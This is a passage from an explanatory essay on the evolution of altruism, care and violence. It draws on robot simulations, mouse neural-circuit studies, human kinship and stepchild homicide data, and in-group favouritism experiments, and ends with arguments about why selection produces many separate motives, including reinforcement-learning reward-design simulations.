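The algebra almost guarantees this if mutations have small effects and rewards simply add up. The first condition did not hold in the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined, where more than 40 per cent of moderate mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and the effect of a mutation usually depended on the robot's other genes. The rule still held, which answers part of the 2010 criticism by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson. But rewards did add up, so the experiment does not test cases like the joint raid, where the gain depends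 on what a partner does.

The robots are especially useful for separating the three readings because anyone can inspect their entire "mind". Nothing in it represented relatedness or fitness. The robots looked identical, started in random positions and had no memory, so they couldn't recognise clones or track who had shared. The computer counted points and copied genes, but the robots had no access to either process. A robot that evolved among clones would have kept sharing if moved into a group of strangers, and would have left fewer descendants than its neighbours. The selection reading is therefore true of these robots and the motive reading is false. The as-if reading holds only while the robots stay in the kind of group they evolved in.

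*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) describes a similar result in other simulated robots, which could help a partner that was either always a clone or always random. Over 500 generations, helping rose to high levels in all ten runs with clones. In the ten runs with random partners, the robots became efficient foragers that helped less often than they would have by accident.

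### Neurons for care and neurons for attack

A mouse's brain is far more complicated than a robot's network of 33 connections, and it might represent something closer to genetic success. Researchers can't read out a mouse's goals, but they can find neurons that are active when it cares for or attacks pups, and then switch them on or off.

Virgin male laboratory mice typically attack pups, while virgin females usually look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) traced care in both sexes to a group of neurons deep in the brain that produce the signalling molecule galanin. They used a virus to make these neurons sensitive to light in six virgin males, then shone light on them through an optical fibre whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Without the light, the males attacked in 18 of 19 trials. With it,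 they attacked in 2 of 18 and often groomed the pup instead.

Wu and colleagues also destroyed the neurons in other mice. Of 14 fathers that had lost more than half of them, only two still cared for pups, compared with nine of 12 fathers in the control group. Virgin females with similar losses cared for pups less, and many attacked them. Mothers and fathers neglected pups but did not attack them. Losing the capacity for care therefore doesn't by itself make a mouse violent, and parenthood must also suppress attacks in some other way.

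Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, studied neurons with the opposite effect. Wild female mice that have never had young often kill pups, whereas nursing mothers care for them. The team used light to activate a group of neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region that connects the brain's smell and emotion centres with the preoptic area. According to *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, a 2024 review, this suppressed maternal care and caused females that weren't normally infanticidal to attack pups. The females behaved normally again when the light went off.

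*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a review of this research by Jamieson and Kohl (2026), explains that these attack neurons and a group of care neurons in the preoptic area inhibit each other in both sexes. An animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between the two groups.

Another group of neurons, in a nearby region, is active when mice of either sex attack infants but not when they fight adults. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* reports that silencing these neurons reduced attacks by virgin males, and activating them disrupted care by virgin females.

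A mother that attacks an intruder to protect her pups is both violent and caring, but here too the violence has its own mechanism. In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025) identified neurons that are quiet in a female until she nurses. The same type of neuron takes part in fights between males. Jamieson and Kohl note that the hormones prolactin and oxytocin make these neurons more excitable in mothers, which then defend the nest but nurse and retrieve their pups less. Selection may favour nursing and attacking for the same reason, even though the two behaviours compete within the mother.

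The evidence for opposed mechanisms is strong, but some of their parts affect more than one behaviour. Silencing the attack neurons that Mei and colleagues studied also reduces mating and ordinary aggression in males. In the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, weak stimulation of one group of neurons makes males groom pups, while strong stimulation of the same group can make them kill the pups. Jamieson and Kohl therefore reject the idea that each behaviour has its own circuit.

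### How mating turns attackers into fathers

A male mouse changes his behaviour towards pups about three weeks after mating. Wu and colleagues found that males attacked pups one or two days after mating, and still did at 10 to 12 days. By days 17 to 20, just before their own pups were born, none attacked and half behaved like parents. By days 25 to 27, all of them behaved like parents. Hrdy's explanation of infanticide in langurs fits this timing, since pups born three weeks after a male mates are likely to be his.

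A father mouse does not need to recognise pups as his own to care for them. *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* (2026) tested this by removing fathers' mates and litters and, six hours later, giving each father three unfamiliar pups unrelated to him. Every father carried the pups to the nest, whereas 39 per cent of virgin males attacked such pups and 56 per cent ignored them. Like a bird feeding a cuckoo chick, the fathers were responding to circumstances that usually accompany paternity.

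Smell is another such cue. Wu and colleagues bred male mice in which the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals on contact, did not work properly. As virgins, these males rarely attacked pups, and many cared for them. The defect removed the signal that normally sets off an attack, without changing how closely the males were related to the pups.

Part of the change after mating seems to depend on oxytocin. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) describes neurons that signal to the preoptic area and promote infanticide. Oxytocin-producing neurons inhibit these infanticide neurons through intermediate cells. Males normally become less infanticidal as the birth approaches, but artificially activating the infanticide neurons disrupts this decline.

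### The search for a shared control signal

A central system that estimates genetic success could still control the care and attack neurons. Stimulation experiments can't rule this out, because they bypass whatever normally activates those neurons. Stimulation can also produce unnatural behaviour. Shining light on the galanin neurons made males groom pups, but didn't make them build nests or carry pups to them. It also made fathers groom so much that they spent less time crouching over their young.

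Researchers have found several signals that feed into these neurons. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025), activating one group of upstream neurons raised the proportion of active care neurons in mothers from about 8 to 48 per cent, even with no pups present. It also increased parenting in virgin females. Hunger has the opposite effect. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) links attacks by virgin females to hunger neurons that inhibit parenting circuits. Whether a hungry female attacks depends on the balance of two sex hormones. Jamieson and Kohl report that females already used to pups don't attack even when deprived of food.

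Hunger and hormones are both relevant to whether raising young would succeed, so a brain that combines them does part of what a calculation of fitness would do. But responding to a few cues, each with its own effect, is far from estimating how many descendants would result. Even a chemical that acts on both systems doesn't necessarily carry the same signal to each. In *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that one set of serotonin neurons promotes care in mothers, while a different set suppresses contact with pups in virgin females.

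Nobody has yet found a place in the mouse brain that weighs care and attack by their effect on genetic success. This is only moderate evidence that none exists because, according to Jamieson and Kohl, it is still largely unknown where and how the brain combines hunger, stress, hormones and other internal states. Most of the evidence also comes from laboratory mice, which people have bred for many generations and which are less aggressive than wild ones. Males help to raise young in only 3 to 5 per cent of mammal species, so the change in male mice may not be typical. Li and colleagues (2024) have begun studying mandarin voles, in which both sexes may either care for infants or kill them.

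The fathers that adopted strangers' pups don't settle whether the animals were trying to spread their genes either. A father with that goal who couldn't tell his own pups from others might reasonably treat any pup in his nest as his own. A stronger test would give fathers a cue they can demonstrably use to recognise unrelated pups. If they still cared for those pups when doing so harmed their own, it would be much harder to argue that they were trying to spread their genes.

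## Evidence from people: kinship, group loyalty and war

Evidence from people is richer than evidence from any other animal. A mouse cannot report whether it cares about its pups or only reacts to their smell, but people can tell researchers what they want, pay to get it, and choose between helping friends and harming enemies when an experiment separates the two. Police records also show whom people kill. This evidence is harder to interpret, however, because people respond to laws, customs and gossip as well as to evolved dispositions.

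### Enduring pain for relatives

People do more everyday favours for friends than for relatives. According to *Altruism among siblings* (2009), the preference reverses when helping requires a large sacrifice, such as donating a kidney. Much of the evidence for this reversal comes from questionnaires, in which people can say they would donate a kidney without having to do it.

In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) had participants endure pain to earn money for themselves or a relative. Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair, with nothing under them, for as long as they could bear it. The pain increases with time and rises steeply after about 100 seconds. Before each trial, the researchers told the participant who would receive the money: the participant, a parent or sibling (r = 0.5), a more distant relative such as an aunt or nephew (r = 0.25), or a cousin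 (r = 0.125). In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned the recipient 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position, so 140 seconds earned a cousin £2.80.

In this task, the pay per second stays the same while the pain grows. A participant who followed Hamilton's rule would therefore stop when the pain of one more second outweighed the relative's gain from it multiplied by r, their relatedness. Participants should hold out longer for closer relatives, but because the pain rises steeply, the times should vary proportionally less than r.

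The students held out longer for closer relatives. This trend accounted for 47 per cent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.47). That is a large effect, though part of it came from the effort students made for themselves. They held the position longer for parents and siblings than for aunts and nephews, but they did not hold it longer for aunts and nephews than for cousins. The men held it longer for cousins than for aunts and nephews. In a second experiment, with 40 London students, the trend was almost as strong (0.45). *Kinship and altruism* also reports a preference for closer kin among Zulu participants in South Africa.

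A few pounds will not change how many children a cousin has, so the experiment supports the selection reading only indirectly, by showing the kind of preference that selection would favour. The immediate cause of that preference may be affection. In a study of how far people travel to see relatives, emotional closeness fully explained the effect of relatedness among distant kin. However, people travelled farther to see parents, children and siblings even after the researchers controlled for closeness.

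Affection in turn depends on cues. Research on siblings suggests that people treat someone as a brother or sister if they saw their mother care for that person as a baby, or if the two lived together for many years as children. These cues usually identify real siblings, but they would also lead people to treat a baby swapped at the hospital as a sibling. Kinship terms don't always match genetic relatedness either. Madsen and colleagues note that some kinship systems class a father's brother's sons as brothers, although their relatedness (r) is only 0.125.

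### Killing within the family

In Detroit in 1972, 19 per cent of homicide victims were related to their killers by marriage and 6 per cent by blood. In Miami in 1980, the figures were 10 per cent and 1.8 per cent. These shares mean little alone, since people spend more time with some relatives than with others. But blood relatives killed each other far less often than unrelated people who shared a home. Kinship influences who joins an attack as well as who is attacked, since two people who commit a murder together are often blood relatives.

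Spousal homicide is a poor test of Hamilton's rule. Spouses' relatedness (r) is usually about zero, but any children they have together give them a strong common interest, and a man who kills his children's mother often damages his own reproduction. Homicide rates can also change faster than genes do. In the United States, unmarried couples who lived together once had a much higher rate of partner homicide than married couples, but the difference had disappeared by 2005.

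### Stepchildren

Stepparents provide a better test, because they act as parents to a child who carries none of their genes by descent. In *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination* (2001), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson analysed 129 cases from 1974 to 1990 in which Canadian men beat a child under five to death. All the men lived with the child's mother. The table gives deaths per million children a year.

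| | Genetic fathers | Stepfathers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to the mother | 1.8 | 70.6 | 40 |
| Living with her unmarried | 30.6 | 576.5 | 19 |
| All | 2.6 | 321.6 | 123 |

The overall ratio is higher than the ratio for either married or unmarried men because half of the stepfathers were unmarried, compared with 3 per cent of the genetic fathers, and unmarried men in both groups were more likely to kill. The ratio of 123 that made this research famous therefore combines the effects of being a stepfather and being unmarried. Even the highest rate in the table is less than one fatal beating a year per thousand stepchildren.

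The philosopher David Buller proposed that officials detect and record abuse by stepparents more readily than the same abuse by genetic parents. In *Reply to David Buller*, Daly and Wilson answered that the papers he cited are very different from his account of them. They had already made a better argument in 2001, that stepparents are most overrepresented in the most severe cases. Authorities are least likely to miss these cases, since a child's death nearly always prompts an investigation.

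A Swedish study found no excess risk to stepchildren, but it pooled all children up to 15. Babies and toddlers are the most likely victims and the least likely to have a stepparent, so pooling the ages hides the effect. Daly and Wilson recalculated the rates for ages one to four and found 31.7 deaths per million from stepparents and 3.8 from genetic parents, although the stepparent rate was based on only four deaths.

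Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, repeated the research with records from England and Wales for 2000 to 2015. Genetic fathers had killed 176 children under five and stepfathers 50, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. But genetic fathers outnumbered stepfathers by about 55 to 1 in two-parent families with children that young, so the risk from a stepfather was about 16 times the risk from a genetic father (55 divided by 3.5).

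That figure is too high, because the police often recorded a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere, while the population surveys counted only men in the household. When Nobes and colleagues left out men who lived apart from the child, the ratio fell to 11. Stepfathers are also younger on average, and young fathers of both kinds kill more often. Adjusting for age reduced the ratio to about 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. For children aged five and over, stepfathers who lived with the child posed no greater risk than genetic fathers.

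Nobes and colleagues think the result for older children is a problem for the evolutionary explanation, since a stepchild is no more related to the stepfather at ten than at two. The objection is reasonable, but it rests on only 27 deaths, three of them caused by stepfathers. With so few deaths, the risk from stepfathers could be anywhere from a third to more than three times the risk from genetic fathers. Older children also died in different ways, more often by arson or stabbing than by beating.

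In *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* (2022), Daly called the new British data useful but rejected the conclusion that earlier work had exaggerated the effect. Nobes replied in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"* (2023) that age and other differences between the men probably explain most or all of the excess. Both sides accept that young stepchildren are at substantially greater risk, but they disagree about whether the lack of a genetic tie is the reason.

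Comparing children within a single household holds the man's age, income and temper constant. Daly and Wilson cite studies from two Canadian cities of abusive homes with both stepchildren and children of the current couple. In 9 of 10 homes in one city and 19 of 22 in the other, only the stepchildren were abused. The samples are small and cover abuse rather than murder, but a violent temperament alone would not produce this pattern. These comparisons can't separate the effect of genes from that of early care, since a man has usually known his own child from birth and met his stepchild later.

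Even if the evolutionary explanation is right, these killings are not a way of spreading genes. A langur that kills an infant may soon father one of his own, but a man who beats a toddler to death is likely to lose his partner and his freedom. Daly and Wilson call such abuse "presumably non-adaptive". In their account, selection favoured parental love that is usually weaker towards other people's children, and violence sometimes occurs where that love is missing. Selection therefore explains which children are at risk better than it explains the violence itself.

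### Favouring insiders without harming outsiders

In Choi and Bowles's simulation of war, altruism and hostility spread together. This raises the question of whether real people who are generous to insiders also want to hurt outsiders. In 2006 a team from the University of Zurich published an experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. One player received 10 kina, the local currency, and decided how much to give a second player who had nothing. A third player had 5 kina and could spend one or two kina to punish the first player, who lost three for each one spent. The researchers varied which clan each player came from.

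Punishers spent much more to protect victims from their own clan than victims from the other one, and the offender's clan made little difference. If the punishers had wanted to hurt outsiders, they would have punished offenders from the other clan especially heavily, whoever the victim was. The first players also gave less when the punisher came from their own clan, because they expected leniency.

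A player in that game could harm someone only by punishing. In 2008 the psychologists Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game that offers help and harm separately. Two teams of three play at the same time, and each player has three choices:

- keep some money
- give it up to benefit their own team
- give it up to benefit their own team by the same amount and also take money from the other team

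Both gifts help the team equally, so anyone who chooses the harmful one must want the other side to lose, or at least to fall behind. About 6 per cent chose it. When the researchers removed the harmless gift, so that players could help their team only by hurting the other, about 30 per cent did so. Most of these players were apparently willing to harm the other team as a side effect of helping their own, but did not seek the harm.

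The teams in that experiment were strangers with no history. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied people who had reasons for hostility. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs and gave each a stake worth €40, but paid only six, chosen at random. When fans had all three options, 56 per cent helped their team harmlessly and 23 per cent chose to harm the other side. Fans chose harm no more often against a hated rival than against another team of fans from their own club, which suggests that many wanted to win rather than to hurt an enemy.

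Hostility had more effect on whether fans withheld help. In another version of the game, players could pay to help their own team alone or, at no extra cost, help the other team too. When the other team were fans of their club's greatest rival, 60 per cent of participants paid to help only their own team.

Weisel and Böhm then tested 1,550 students who supported mainstream German political parties. Some faced supporters of the far-right NPD, whom they regarded as morally opposed to them. In the version with a harmful option, about half of the students who gave up their money chose to harm the NPD supporters. In the version where contributors could help the NPD supporters for free, 85 per cent chose not to. Moral opposition therefore led to more harm than sporting rivalry did, but many people who would not help the other side also chose not to harm it.

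These findings count against the idea that altruism and hostility always occur together. They are less directly relevant to Choi and Bowles's model, which concerns war rather than small sums of money. A raid also resembles the version of the game without the harmless option, since nobody can defend a village or seize land for it without hurting the other side. In that version, 58 per cent of the football fans contributed. Loyalty can therefore lead to war with very little hatred if fighting is the only way to help the group.

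### Harm under competition and threat

Competition can turn indifference to outsiders into hostility. Lorenz Goette and colleagues (2012) studied trainee officers in the Swiss Army, which assigns them to platoons at random, so officers in the same platoon start with no more in common than officers in different ones. Without competition, officers mainly punished people who had failed to cooperate. When the researchers introduced cues of competition between platoons, officers punished outsiders more harshly, whether or not the outsiders had cooperated. The platoons were only weeks old, and relatedness can't explain the change.

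Fear has a similar effect. In 2016 Robert Böhm and two colleagues reported that players were more willing to pay to harm another group when that group could attack theirs. Some struck in retaliation and others to prevent an attack. Each side may then arm itself for defence and look aggressive to the other. Experiments in which outsiders can do no damage may underestimate how often people would attack a real enemy, because such experiments remove one of the main reasons to attack.

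### The oxytocin studies

For a time, the hormone oxytocin seemed to explain both sides of group loyalty. In 2010 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. In the first experiment, 49 men played the game with harmless and harmful gifts. Oxytocin increased the harmless gifts to their own team but not the harmful ones. In further experiments, it made men less cooperative towards outsiders mainly when the outsiders could exploit the group. De Dreu's team concluded that oxytocin promotes a tendency to "tend and defend".

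The research behind this conclusion has fared badly. In 2016 Hasse Walum and colleagues estimated that the typical oxytocin experiment with healthy people had only a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. When experiments are that weak, many published positive results will be false or exaggerated. The same year, a Belgian laboratory combined its published and unpublished experiments and found no reliable effect overall. In 2020 a replication with 677 men failed to confirm the field's best-known finding, that oxytocin makes people more trusting.

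None of these projects repeated De Dreu's group game exactly. But in a 2019 experiment, De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin helped groups coordinate attacks, which fits poorly with an effect limited to defence. The 2010 studies are now only weak evidence that a single chemical links love of insiders to hostility towards outsiders.

### Reputation, norms and culture

People might favour their own group for reasons other than kinship or war. A good reputation brings future help from those who hear of it, most of whom belong to one's own group. Alternatively, parents and institutions such as churches and courts may teach people whom they should trust. Favouritism should disappear when nobody is watching if it depends on reputation, but should vary widely between countries if it depends on institutions.

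Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested both with 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 decisions about how much of 10 units of money to send to a partner, who would receive double the amount sent. The partner was from the same country, from another country, or of unstated nationality. For half of the decisions, the researchers told participants that their choices would be published online under a pseudonym.

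On average, people gave 41 per cent of the money, and they gave 0.22 standard deviations more to compatriots than to others. A randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to anyone else about 56 per cent of the time. This favouritism was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries.

Neither prediction matched the results well. People gave slightly more (0.09 standard deviations) to everyone when their choices were public, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private. Neither the quality of a country's institutions nor its religiosity, kinship customs or rate of infectious disease predicted how much its people favoured compatriots. This favouritism varied far more within countries than between them. Overall giving, regardless of the partner's nationality, did differ between countries and was associated with institutions and norms.

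The money was mostly hypothetical, but using real payments in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference. Being identified only by a pseudonym also poses little threat to anyone's reputation, and people used to gossip may behave as if someone were always watching. Romano and colleagues found that people expected more generosity from compatriots and that this expectation explained part of the favouritism, a pattern that resembles reciprocity more than kinship.

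Nations are far too recent for people to have evolved loyalty to them in particular. At most, the uniformity across countries could reflect an evolved readiness to side with whatever group one belongs to, with each society defining the group. Similar teaching could also produce similar favouritism, since nearly every country has a flag, a school system and a national news service.

Culture could even replace genes in the theory of altruism and war. In 2009 Adrian Bell and colleagues compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8 per cent of the variation in people's answers to a survey of values lay between countries, compared with about 0.5 per cent of genetic variation. Bowles's formula gives the largest disadvantage to fighters at which a readiness to fight can still spread through war. For very large groups, that limit is about 17 times as high if the readiness is learned as it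 is if the readiness is inherited. A learned readiness would spread because defeated people adopted the winners' customs, even if those who fought left fewer descendants than those who stayed at home. The spread of genes would then no longer explain the fighting.

### Identity fusion

Some people feel so strongly about a group that they no longer separate its fate from their own. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues call this identity fusion. In one of their measures, people choose from a series of pictures with a small circle for themselves and a large one for the group. Those who pick the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused.

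In 2010 Swann and colleagues asked Spanish students to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill several other Spaniards. Students who felt fused with Spain were much more likely to say they would jump in front of the trolley. They also said they would die for other Europeans, but not for Americans. The students risked nothing by answering, so researchers have looked for people who had already risked their lives for others.

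During the 2011 revolution in Libya, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions. Almost all reported fusion with both their families and their battalions. When the researchers made them choose the stronger bond, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose the battalion over the family, compared with 28 per cent of those in supporting roles. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether combat created the bond or men with stronger bonds went to the front.

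In *Dying for the group*, Whitehouse (2018) proposed that the bond often comes from suffering together. People who go through a terrible experience come to see it as part of who they are, and so see others who went through it as sharing something essential with them, much as relatives share blood. If an enemy then threatens the group, they will fight and die for it. Swann and colleagues had reported experimental support for part of this in 2014. Reminding fused people in several countries of values or biology they shared with their compatriots made them more willing to die for their country, apparently because they saw their compatriots more as family.

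Fighters' feelings do not change their genetic interests. Suppose a man who would have had two children dies saving five comrades, each of whom goes on to have two. If they were his brothers, his inclusive fitness would change by −2 + (0.5 × 10) = +3. If they were Libyans from other families, with a relatedness (r) of 0.02, it would change by −2 + (0.02 × 10) = −1.8. He might feel the same love and make the same choice in both cases, but selection would favour the choice only if the men were his brothers.

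This has at least two evolutionary explanations. In small ancestral bands, people who had endured hardship together were often kin, so shared suffering may mislead people into treating unrelated comrades as relatives, much as a cuckoo chick in the nest misleads its host. Alternatively, fusion may have directly benefited people who were not related. In 2017, Whitehouse and colleagues published a mathematical model in which costly cooperation evolves among people who cooperate only with those who shared their past experiences. Neither explanation requires the fighter to have genetic success as a goal, and under the first he acts against it.

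Fusion need not lead to violence. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Americans who felt fused with their country were more likely to help the victims, especially if they thought of the victims as family. In Whitehouse's theory, the violence depends on an outside threat, which is consistent with the experiments on competition and fear.

### Whether empathy is selfish

An important objection to Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy is also based on the feeling of being one with somebody. In the 1981 experiment, 44 women could take electric shocks in place of a student called Elaine. The table shows how many of the 11 women in each group agreed.

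| | Could leave at once | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The groups were small, but the gap between 18 and 91 per cent among women who could leave is too large to attribute to chance. So a wish to end their own distress doesn't explain why the more empathetic women helped.

Egoists, who hold that people always ultimately seek their own benefit, proposed other selfish motives for helping, and Batson and colleagues tested several of them. One was the fear of looking callous, but in a 1986 experiment, empathetic people offered more time to a lonely student even when nobody would learn of their decision. Another was the pleasure of having helped. People with that motive should be disappointed if the problem solves itself, yet empathetic people were about as pleased when the other person escaped the shocks without their help.

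In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better themselves. They gave participants a placebo and told some that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants helped less despite their empathy. Batson's team replied with experiments in which empathetic people helped as much even when they expected something else to improve their mood. The placebo may have distracted people from the victim, so the dispute is not clearly settled.

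Cialdini later argued that help isn't selfless if people give it to those they regard as part of themselves. In 1997 his team asked people to imagine a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and measured how far they felt at one with that person, partly with overlapping circles like those used in research on fusion. The sense of oneness predicted willingness to help, and once the researchers controlled for it, empathy didn't improve the prediction.

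This objection is weaker than it seems. A woman who could not tell herself from Elaine would have no reason to change places with her, because she would expect the same person to get the shocks either way. Her offer makes sense only if she knows that she will feel the pain instead of Elaine. Oneness may explain why she cares about Elaine, much as kinship explains why parents care about their children, but it doesn't make Elaine's welfare her own.

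Selfless concern for one person can lead people to harm others, even when they bear them no ill will. In a 1995 study by Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Among participants asked to imagine how Sheri felt, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those asked to stay objective.

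## Why selection for reproduction produces many separate motives

The participants who moved Sheri up the waiting list wanted to help a sick child they had never met. Someone whose supergoal was to spread their own genes would have had little reason to help her. Yet it seems that selection should favor such a person, because a mind devoted entirely to reproduction should leave more descendants than one distracted by music, revenge and other people's children. Any account of evolved motives has to explain why selection didn't produce that mind.

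### Adaptation-executers

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is an evolved mechanism, such as an eye or a taste for salt, that spread because it helped ancestors or their kin to reproduce. Selection determined which mechanisms an animal inherits, but it doesn't adjust the animal's behaviour to each occasion. That behaviour depends on the inherited mechanisms and the animal's surroundings, whether or not it helps the animal to reproduce.

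Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thought of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her reproduction, and there may be no answer. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which humans evolved. They accept that some mechanisms pursue goals, but expect these to be ones like staying warm or protecting an infant.

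The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species could come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides (1990) replied in *The Past Explains the Present*, where they argued that such theories confuse the "goal" of selection with the goal of the organism, an easy mistake because selection itself resembles the pursuit of a goal. They accept that researchers can treat animals as fitness-maximisers when building models, provided they remember that this is a metaphor. They think that behaviour that increases fitness today does so because present conditions still resemble past ones.

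The two views make different predictions about situations that an animal's ancestors never met. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary adding machine that benefits from turning the numbers it meets into 67. One ancestor acquired a reflex to add 4 to 63. Its descendants acquired further reflexes, one at a time, to add 5 to 62, 7 to 60, 3 to 64, 2 to 65 and 1 to 66. Someone who watched the machine handle these six numbers would conclude that it was aiming for 67 and knew how to subtract. But when the machine meets 61, which its ancestors never met, it adds 8 and gets 69, whereas a machine aiming for 67 would add 6.

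The difference also matters when conditions change. If 68 became the best number, a machine that could subtract would need only a new target, but the machine with reflexes would go on producing 67 until mutation and selection had changed all six reflexes one by one.

One objection is that executing adaptations may be how organisms maximise fitness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue maximised the value of its position by executing instructions. On this view, an animal maximises the reproduction it expects and goes wrong only when its expectations are out of date. But Deep Blue chose its moves by calculating a score for the positions it considered, and nobody has found a similar score for genetic success in an animal's brain. The objection could also attribute any failure to reproduce to a mistaken expectation, which makes it untestable unless correcting the expectation should change the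 behaviour. That is hard to try with a mouse, but people can learn how an act affects their chances of having children.

### Why selection did not install one supergoal

Tooby and Cosmides also went too far in writing that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a creature that cares only about inclusive fitness. It would eat because it knows that starving animals don't reproduce. It would have sex only to conceive, and would give up sweets if they became harmful to reproduction. After menopause, a female would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden to them, and then kill herself. Such a creature involves no contradiction, so we need to explain why none exists.

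One reason is that it is very hard to calculate how an act will affect an animal's descendants. Sugary fruit eaten in autumn becomes fat, which may keep an animal alive through the winter to mate in spring and give birth in summer. No animal without human reasoning could work that out, but it doesn't need to if fruit tastes good. People would have struggled too, since much of what biologists know about inclusive fitness, reciprocal help and social signals is less than a century old. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent trying to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge would fail badly.

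An animal couldn't easily learn the links from experience either, because the feedback comes too late. Sweetness rewards a bite of fruit within seconds, but the birth that the fruit made possible comes months later, after thousands of other acts, and grandchildren come years after that. By then, the animal has already made most of the decisions that this feedback might have improved.

The order in which abilities evolved also mattered. Animals learned from pleasure and pain for many millions of years before any of them could reason abstractly. When human ancestors began to plan, they already had drives to eat, mate, protect their young and compete for status. Using planning to satisfy those drives took a relatively small change. Replacing them all with one abstract goal would have meant redesigning the brain, but selection can only keep or discard small modifications, each of which has to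 work when it appears.

Genes would also have had trouble specifying inclusive fitness as a goal. A gene can help build a receptor that responds to sugar, but no sense organ detects inclusive fitness. The concept is abstract, because relatedness is measured against the rest of the population. Genes would have had to build the concept and enough knowledge to apply it into a newborn's brain. A human programmer might manage this by rewriting the whole system at once.

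These obstacles would have made it hard for selection to produce a mind with one supergoal. They don't show whether such a mind would have reproduced more if it had appeared.

### The optimal reward problem

Computer scientists can test this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an evolutionary account of these rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further and ran two sets of simulations. The framework has three parts:

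- The fitness function, F, scores a learner's whole life. If h is the history of everything the learner observed and did, its fitness is F(h).
- The reward function, r, gives the learner a number at each moment. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over its life.
- The search compares many reward functions. For each one, it places learners in a range of environments, lets them live, and averages their fitness.

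The best reward function, r\*, is the one with the highest average:

r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

The maximum is over all the reward functions the learner could have, and E is the average over environments and lives. F corresponds to the criterion of selection and r to the animal's basic motives. One candidate is a reward for fitness itself, such as one point for each birth. The best reward function therefore can't do worse than a reward for fitness, but it may do better.

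In one simulation, a bird looks for worms on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the far end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each life lasts 10,000 steps, and fitness is the number of worms eaten.

The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation and uses these counts to plan. But it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. It can't remember that it has just checked a corridor and found nothing.

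Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = (a × eating) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here "eating" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term, a reward for novelty, is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken 20 steps ago. The table shows averages over 200 lives.

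| Reward | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on novelty (b) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| For fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its counts kept predicting food where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random did more than 50 times as well. The most successful bird was rewarded mainly for novelty, so it searched the corridors systematically. An action it had not taken for 20 steps earned 0.94, more than six times the extra reward for a meal. Without some reward for eating, it would usually have ignored the worms it found.

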